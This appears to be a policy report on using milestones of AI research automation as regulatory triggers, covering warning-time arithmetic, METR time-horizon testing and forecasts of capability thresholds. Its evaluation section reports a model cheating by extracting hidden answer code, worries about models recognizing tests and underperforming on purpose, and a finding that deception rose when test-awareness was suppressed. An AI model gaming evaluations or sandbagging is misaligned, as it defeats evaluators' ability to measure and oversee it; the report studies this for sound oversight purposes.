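# Milestones of AI research automation as policy triggers: what can be seen, by whom, and how early

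## Milestones, signals and the time a warning leaves

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and development. In a limited form, a researcher asks a chatbot for hypotheses. In the fullest form, teams of AI agents (programs that carry out long chains of steps on their own) plan experiments, run them and build the next model with little human involvement. The leading companies are somewhere in between and are moving quickly toward the fullest form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. It also reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence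 explosion?*, cite both figures and think AI is on track to take over most of this work within a few years.

Companies and governments want to know when the automation of AI research calls for action. One tool is a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that, once met, sets off a stated response, such as tighter security or a report to a regulator. Several AI companies' safety policies already include triggers for research automation, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. A trigger can work as written and still leave too little time to respond. Whether there is enough time depends on what the trigger measures, who can observe it, and how long each step takes between the first sign and the response.

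### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Next, they run the experiments. For a large training run, this means spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure and sometimes intervening during the run. Finally, they analyse the results and use them to develop new ideas.

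AI has moved into these stages unevenly, and coding is furthest along. In some tests AI systems have beaten human experts at predicting which of two research ideas will score better on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. They also draw charts and find patterns across experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on whether AI systems can troubleshoot a big training run. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026.

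Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates progress, so their definition assumes a speed-up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues mean only that AI carries out part of the work. The second definition is more useful for policy because it lets a regulator ask separately whether progress has sped up, which a regulator needs to do.

### Why the pace matters

If AI does more of the research that produces more capable AI, progress could accelerate. AISI is concerned that such speed-ups could outrun the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds two slower processes, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand and respond. Overseeing the research also becomes harder, because automated researchers produce more code and decisions per week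 for people to review, while the reviewers lose the hands-on familiarity that lets them notice mistakes.

Chan, Winter and colleagues work through one estimate of how fast AI progress might become. It rests on a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. Estimates from historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If it stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, a government that needed twelve months to bring in a rule would see as much progress in that time as ten years would bring at today's rate.

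That estimate is conditional and rests on little data, and the same paper lists obstacles that could prove it wrong. AI might also speed up safety research and the work of government. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues give a reason to expect safety work to lag. Automation does best where success is easy to measure, and the results of safety work are harder to measure, particularly if models hide misbehaviour.

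### Three kinds of milestone

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron in January. Heron is fictional and so are all its dates and numbers.

In February the company finds in its own tests that Heron succeeds half the time on research tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. This is a **capability milestone**, a level of performance that a model reaches in tests. Researchers at the company start giving Heron real work, and by June it does 30% of the company's research with only high-level supervision. This is a **deployment milestone**, a level of AI use in a company's own research. The company releases Heron to the public in November. The following February, AI progress at the company doubles in speed, but nobody can tell yet because it takes several data points to detect a change of trend. In August analysts have enough new models to measure the change. This is an **effect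 milestone**, a measured change in the speed of AI progress that is attributed to AI.

What each party can see, and when, differs a good deal:

| Milestone | Developer | Contracted evaluator | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February, from its own tests | Spring, if the company grants early access | When the company reports, or at release in November | November, by testing the released version |
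| Deployment | June, from internal records | Only if the contract covers internal use | When a law or an agreement brings a report | When the company chooses to publish |
| Effect | August, perhaps with suspicions earlier | August, if it has internal data | After the developer or evaluator passes it on | Later and more roughly, from the run of released models |

Between January and November, Heron is in internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that made it, and outsiders may not know it exists. Toner and colleagues found that real developers often use new models for research before releasing them, and OpenAI spent six months on safety work and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

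The gap may widen if companies keep more of their advanced systems internal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would publicly release models that can meaningfully accelerate AI research, half expected companies to keep them in-house and a fifth expected release. The most common reasons for secrecy were competitive advantage and scarce computing power. In favor of release, ten interviewees said that investors want revenue, which requires a product. The team had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical. One interviewee suggested that a company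 could keep its strongest model and sell a smaller one trained to imitate it. This matters for the last column of the table, because the public would then be testing a different model from the one doing the research.

### The timing rule

Three delays separate a sign from an authority that can act on it. The *measurement lag* runs from the sign's appearance until someone has measured it well enough to rely on. The *determination lag* runs from that measurement until someone with authority declares the threshold met. The *disclosure lag* runs from the declaration until an outside authority knows. What remains before the change is the warning time:

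*warning time = (date of the consequential change − date the sign appears) − measurement lag − determination lag − disclosure lag*

The authority then needs its own *response time*, from learning of the crossing until its measure takes effect. A trigger is early enough only if

*warning time ≥ response time.*

Heron's capability milestone is another example, again with invented numbers. The sign appears in February, and the change that worries the regulator, a doubling of the pace of progress, comes the next February, so the lead is 12 months. An outside evaluator needs three months, until May, to repeat the tests and rule out flukes. The company's safety committee takes two more months, until July, to declare the threshold met. The declaration goes into a periodic report that reaches the regulator three months later, in October. The warning time is 12 − 3 − 2 − 3 = 4 months. If the regulator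 needs seven months to bring an emergency rule into force, the rule starts in May, three months after the change, even though nobody was negligent.

If the regulator had already drafted a rule and could respond in four months, it would act just in time. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

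Even then the margin is fragile, because the lead depends on how fast the remaining research goes. Heron's lead is 12 months only if research continues at its old pace until the change. If research ran 1.5 times as fast from the start, the same work would take 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 months. The three lags would still add up to eight months, since faster research doesn't make a committee meet sooner, so the report would reach the regulator just as the change began.

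A regulator applying the rule has to forecast the date of the change, and to be on time in most cases it has to plan for the early end of the forecast range. The lags can also overlap. If the evaluator sent its results to the regulator and the company on the same day in May, the regulator would not have to wait for the committee.

The answer also depends on which change counts as consequential. Toner and colleagues point out that AI good enough to automate AI research might still need new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. A regulator concerned with such effects would have more time than the Heron example allows. There would be less time to act on risks that arise inside the company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development, and the date of public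 release is not a useful deadline for addressing those.

### Earlier signs are less certain

A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, and a lagging indicator moves only after the change has begun. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as potential leading indicators "because capabilities precede adoption", and data on companies' use of AI as trailing ones. That is right if the change of interest is automation itself. If it is faster progress, heavy use of AI may come first and give some warning. Whether a measure leads therefore depends on which change it is meant to predict, and people who disagree about whether it leads often have different changes in mind.

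Early signs of a capability do not guarantee that it will be used. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with clear scoring, while real research has vague goals and slow, messy feedback. Good scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. A model may also be too expensive to run at scale or too unreliable to run unsupervised.

Nor does use have to bring acceleration. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

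*1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).*

Heron handles 30% of the research. If that share reflects working time and the tasks follow one another, the company would move only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7) even if Heron did its part instantly. AI would have to take over at least half of the research to double the pace. Other factors may also slow progress. Ideas get harder to find, experiments compete for computing power, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how skilled the staff are.

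Experts disagree about how much these bottlenecks matter. Some participants at the 2025 workshop expected better models to overcome each one, so that gains would compound. Others expected AI to run out of tasks it could do, or research to keep generating new work that only people could handle. Toner and colleagues doubted that data would settle the matter in advance, since each side had a ready explanation for evidence against its view. For example, if a model struggles to operate a mouse, one side may see a limit on general intelligence where the other sees a software problem that someone will soon fix.

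As rough numbers for the Heron case, suppose a model with Heron's test scores has a 60% chance of coming into heavy use, and heavy use has a 50% chance of doubling the pace of progress. When the model reaches the capability milestone, the chance of the doubling is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Suppose also that usage takes one month to measure, and that the determination lag stays at two months and the disclosure lag at three months throughout.

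| Milestone | Lead before the change | Total lags | Warning time | Chance that the change follows or has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months | 30% |
| Deployment | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months | 50% |
| Effect | 0 months | 11 months | −11 months | Near 100% |

None of the three comes early enough for the seven-month response time. Only the capability milestone comes early enough for the four-month response time, and a regulator acting on it would be wrong seven times in ten.

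Capability milestones involve the same trade-off. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, then ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Full automation requires the top rungs, so success there would be strong evidence, but it may show up only shortly before full automation arrives. At the time of their report, they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs. As a partial workaround, they suggest measuring how long models take to get from one rung to the next, which may give some idea of when they will reach the last.

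A warning is a sign that reaches an authority before the change, with enough time left to respond. A confirmation establishes that the change is already under way. It can justify keeping an emergency measure in force or show that an earlier alarm was false. The same measurement can be both. When Heron takes on 30% of the research in June, a regulator worried about oversight has confirmation of a loss of direct human involvement, while a regulator worried about the pace of progress has a warning with even odds.

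## Testing what a model can do before it is released

Heron's first warning sign was its 50% success rate on 40-hour research tasks. That score depends on which tasks the testers chose, which people they timed, how well they set up the model and how they handled cheating. A regulator who wants to act on the score needs to know how much each choice can change it.

### From tasks to a score

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good guide to the procedure. On this web page, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes its measurements of public models.

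Testers first choose self-contained tasks whose results a program can check. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite four public benchmarks as signs of progress. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software, and PaperBench tests whether it can reproduce the results of published AI papers. MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended research engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. Companies also add their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists tasks such as training a language model, building a compiler and writing kernels, the low-level programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips.

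Next, the testers time people on the same tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI and are asked to work fast. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts don't raise much. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. The professionals are new to the material, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a freelancer or a new hire, and less for someone who knows the project.

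On its own, a model can only produce text, so testers connect it to a *scaffold*, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons. Testers call this work elicitation, and when they do too little of it, the score understates what the model can do.

METR then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for cheating and for runs that hit the spending limit too early, and the reviewers correct the scores. The runs take a day in theory, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

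Tests of this kind are better at ruling a threshold out than at showing that a model has passed it. If the threshold is the ability to replace a junior researcher, any model that meets it should manage the test tasks, so a clear failure by a well-equipped model is good evidence that it falls short. Success is weaker evidence that a model meets the threshold, because the job includes much that the tasks leave out.

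### Reading a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model itself works. On tasks it gets right, the model is usually several times faster than a person.

To find the horizon, METR plots each task by human time and success rate and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for short tasks to near zero for very long ones. One way to write the curve is

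*P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)*

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. At *t = H* the fraction *t/H* is 1, so *P* is one half. To read off the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8, which makes *(t/H)ᵇ* equal to 1/4. Heron's *H* is 40 hours. If its *b* is 1, its 80% horizon is 40 ÷ 4 = 10 hours. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of only 24 minutes.

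Which figure matters depends on the work. If a company can check results easily, it can run ten attempts at a long task and keep one that works, so the 50% horizon is informative. For work that nobody will check, even an 80% success rate may be too low. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

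A model with a 50% horizon can still be reliable on some tasks of about that length. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks were in the reliable third could hand them to the model long before its average success rate was high.

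METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, which is a weakness because some rest on very few attempts. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. The uncertainty is therefore mainly in the level of the horizons, which is a problem for a trigger set at a fixed number of hours.

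### Horizons in November 2026

In March 2025, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

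These models are public, and companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford stresses in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The 27-hour figure is therefore best read as some months behind the models doing research inside a company. METR also doesn't test every public model. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured horizon.

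METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. It had already enlarged its set to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Two human attempts per task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. A leading AI company can afford that, but many independent evaluators would struggle to. And if models beat the people who set the baseline, human time becomes a poorer measure of difficulty, because testers would need more skilled people to show where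 the models still fall short.

### When the hard tasks run out

A test is saturated when models score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations, which "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the level of autonomy at issue (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). One test measured how many times faster the model could make a program run. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another LessWrong post. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, passed two of three research tasks that would take an expert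 more than 40 hours.

The success curve shows why a saturated test can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Two hypothetical models have horizons of 200 and 400 hours, and the threshold lies somewhere between. If both attempt 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and *b* is 1, the first should succeed 93% of the time and the second 96%. The expected difference is about one task, which a single faulty scoring program could erase. To rule out a crossing, testers need a task that the tested model fails but a model at the threshold would pass. Once the tested model passes nearly everything, they have no such failures. Its high score doesn't show that it has crossed the threshold either, because the tasks cover only part of the job.

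According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR thought the answers were little evidence either way because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That evidence arrived after the model's release.

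Replacing a test with a staff survey makes the assessment less rigorous and also delays it, because employees can judge a model as a colleague only after working with it. The company's capability milestone therefore moves to a later date, when internal use has begun. Later judgments rest on similar evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic rated the research automation risk as low because the model remained well below the company's human researchers and was speeding up their work in line with existing trends.

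The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, thinks such decisions are based on impressions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He also thinks most of the decisions turn out well. Even so, a regulator can't base a trigger on a number that nobody has fixed in advance.

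### What "before deployment" means

Developers often say they test models before deployment, usually meaning before public release. Anthropic, for example, says it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.6 before "public deployment". By then, a model may have been in internal deployment for a long time, as Heron was. When Anthropic released two later models in November, it reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they had already helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It counted this as prerelease testing, although the engineers were using the models for real work.

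A company can test a model during training by using saved copies, called checkpoints, of the unfinished model. It can also test the finished model before letting staff use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on reviews before internal deployment and on how it covers unreleased models.

Suppose Heron's developer saves a promising checkpoint in December, a month before training ends, and staff begin using the finished model in March. As before, the developer releases the model in November, and the pace of progress doubles the next February.

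| When the test happens | Lead before internal use | Lead before public release | Lead before progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December, on a checkpoint | 3 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| February, before internal use | 1 month | 9 months | 12 months |
| October, before release | None (7 months late) | 1 month | 4 months |

With the same eight months of lags as before, the December test would give the regulator six months of warning and the February test would give four. The regulator would learn of the October test four months after the change. None of the three is early enough for the seven-month emergency rule. If the evaluator took two weeks instead of three months, the December test would give eight and a half months, which is enough, and the February test would give six and a half, just short of seven.

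The earliest tests, run on a checkpoint from partway through training, are also the hardest to interpret. Scores may be low only because the model has not yet gone through the later stages of training, in which developers teach it to use tools and carry out long tasks. Passing a test is strong evidence of a capability, but a model that fails may pass after the next round of training, so the company has to keep repeating the test. Each repeat uses computing power and staff time that researchers want for their own work.

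Testing just before internal use avoids the problem of the unfinished model. It is also the last chance to hold Heron back before the company uses it for research. But staff must go without their best tool until testing ends, so a company in a close race will be tempted to keep the test short.

Outside evaluators often come in at the last stage. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI provided the final version of the model and its unedited reasoning, so METR could see much more than the public can. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and its public summary needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. An evaluation like this can inform a decision about release, but it comes too late for a decision about internal use if staff already have the model.

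### From a score to automated research

Benchmarks are tidier than real research, and in METR's own tests, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results were also substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two held the top places on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

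In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares models' 80% horizons on tests with their 80% horizons on work inside AI companies. He derived the test horizons by converting models' general capability scores into METR-style horizons, and took the others from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the test horizons indirectly, and critics have objected that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the companies' figures. Even if these problems accounted for most of the gap, a regulator would be wrong to read a ten-hour horizon as ten hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

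Poor elicitation has the opposite effect, making a model look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built around such models. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%. Historically, new models in the minimal scaffold had not even matched the previous generation's best agent. An evaluator who tests Heron for two weeks with standard tools could easily miss capabilities that the company's engineers, with months of practice and far more computing power, can draw out.

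Models also cheat. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such cheating may show considerable skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs.

A more serious worry is that a model might recognize a test and hold back. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when told to, but by late 2025 it had seen no evidence that they did so spontaneously. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). That check depends on the model reasoning openly. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model also made METR more confident in its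 conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that a model may behave differently in a test than in a situation it takes to be real. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognizing a test in Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behavior rose by more than it had in earlier models, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. That experiment was about honesty, so it doesn't show that the model hid any research ability. In its August report, Anthropic named as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more widespread than it believes.

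Finally, most tests measure little of a model's ability to choose what to study, the gap that Toner and colleagues had found at the top of their ladder. METR tried to address part of this gap in November by asking models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success at once. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good one. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and said much more work was needed.

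A test score can overstate a model's readiness for research because the tasks are clean, or understate it because the scaffold is weak or the model holds back. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that no other evidence is available as early. Records of AI use, staff surveys and productivity trials all require people to work with the model first. Before March, when the company starts using Heron, a regulator's only evidence about it will be test scores or forecasts that rely on them. After criticizing Anthropic's survey, METR asked the company for more leading indicators. METR's own evaluations had helped to settle a question that the survey could not.

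The case for testing early is strong, but the results support some uses better than others. A high score justifies preparing a rule or sending in outside evaluators, because a government can reverse either step without much difficulty if the model proves less capable than the score suggested. Reassurance is harder to justify, because it requires a model to fail hard tasks even with good equipment and a serious attempt to make it succeed, and testers are running out of hard tasks. METR estimates that the time horizon, the length of task a model has even odds of completing, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would have even odds of completing tasks four times as long as the best public model's horizon today in about seven months.

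## Forecasting when a capability threshold will be crossed

Tests of successive models show how fast an ability is growing, so a regulator can use them to estimate when a later model will cross a threshold. Heron's first sign came in February, a year before the pace of progress doubled. If the regulator had tracked the scores of the company's earlier models, it might have predicted the previous August that a 40-hour model was due around February, which would have given it 18 months of warning instead of 12. But it would have been preparing for a model that did not exist yet and assuming that the trend would hold.

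### From a trend to a date

If time horizons double at regular intervals, then

*time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon ÷ current horizon).*

The best public model that Kinniment and colleagues tested had a horizon of 27 hours. Reaching 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167 ÷ 27), or about 2.6, more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 9.5 months, which puts the crossing in September 2027.

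| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one work-month) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Both thresholds are illustrative, since nobody has shown that AI research becomes automated at 167 hours or at 2,000. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues chose the work-month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. A model with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new employee does. They also expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours, and public models are now in that range.

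The choice of threshold matters as much as the trend. At the faster pace, raising the threshold from a work-month to a work-year delays the forecast date by 13 months. Keeping the threshold at a work-month but assuming the slower pace delays it by nine months.

### Which horizon counts as automation

Forecasters often mean different things by "automated AI research". Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, thinks that when the forecast is only a few years out, changing the definition can easily double or triple the number of years. She distinguishes three levels. At *adequacy*, AI could make at least some progress if every human researcher left. At *parity*, losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, research would go faster without people. In April 2026 she expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years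 later. She also pointed out that adequacy could pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to an AI that could only just do it. None of the three levels corresponds to a known number of hours.

Even "a month of work" is ambiguous, because METR times people who are new to the material. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, a month of an insider's work would be about 830 to 3,000 hours on METR's scale. At the current pace, models would reach that level in 18 to 24 months instead of 9.5.

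The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between 50% and 80% success at two doublings of the time horizon. When horizons doubled every seven months, models took 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about seven months.

Errors in the measured horizon matter more as the threshold gets closer. Kwa and colleagues worked an example from a model with a 39-minute horizon, about eight doublings short of a work-month. If the doubling time were twice as long, the crossing would come 4.8 years later, but if the horizon were half as long, it would come only 0.6 years later. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, the forecast is 9.5 months. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would shift that forecast by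 more than four months, while a 10% error in the doubling time would shift it by about one month.

### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, perhaps to a doubling every four months (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025), but it had only a handful of recent models to go on. That August, Greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). METR (2026) published new estimates in January, when it enlarged its task set, and again in November with harder tasks.

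| Published | Basis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| August 2025 | Models from 2025 only | 4.4 months |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, old tasks | 5.4 months |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, enlarged task set | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, enlarged task set | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | Harder tasks | 3.6 months |

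The estimates are much lower than in early 2025, but they have not fallen steadily. One of the January figures is shorter than November's. The estimates depend heavily on the starting year and on the tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper even though METR was measuring mostly the same models. METR thought the new set was better, but that its tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

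Part of the steepening may be an artefact of the tests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January figures, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. The leading models crossed the easier range in the two years between these releases, which would make any trend that starts in 2023 or 2024 look steeper.

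The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then. Horizons grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This figure is rough, partly because it combines results from two task sets. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so any cheating they missed would make recent horizons too long. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, recent horizons would be too short and the true growth faster.

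### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts based on the long-run trend underestimated progress. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours for November 2026. The actual figure was 27 hours, which the trend would not have reached until around December 2027, more than a year later. The error was small at first. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that several leading models of 2025 arrived one to three months ahead of the trend.

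The tentative four-month figure would have given a much more accurate forecast, 32 hours, but it was based on so few models that a cautious forecaster had good reason to distrust it.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the long-run trend to tasks of one work-month (167 hours) and got an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031. They warned that the range did not account for changes in the trend or differences between their tasks and real work. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030, or as early as the beginning of 2027 if the recent trend continued. Models have not reached 167 hours yet, but even if the doubling time went back to seven months today, they would do so around mid-2028, before the original range begins.

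Another projection from benchmark results has held up well. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) extrapolated METR's trend to suggest that by early 2027 AI agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a 40-hour working week. Getting from one hour to 40 by then requires a doubling roughly every four months. At the November pace, public models will reach 40 hours in late January 2027.

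Some people expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for eight-hour horizons by August of that year, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had AI automating its own research within about two years. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the scenario with GPT-5. The scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. In the scenario, models also solved 85% of the problems on SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75%.

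Two forecasts from early 2026 concern the year now ending. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecast looked far too low, but the November figure of 27 hours is close to the median. One surprising model was a poor reason to abandon the forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That slowdown had not arrived by November, when the time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

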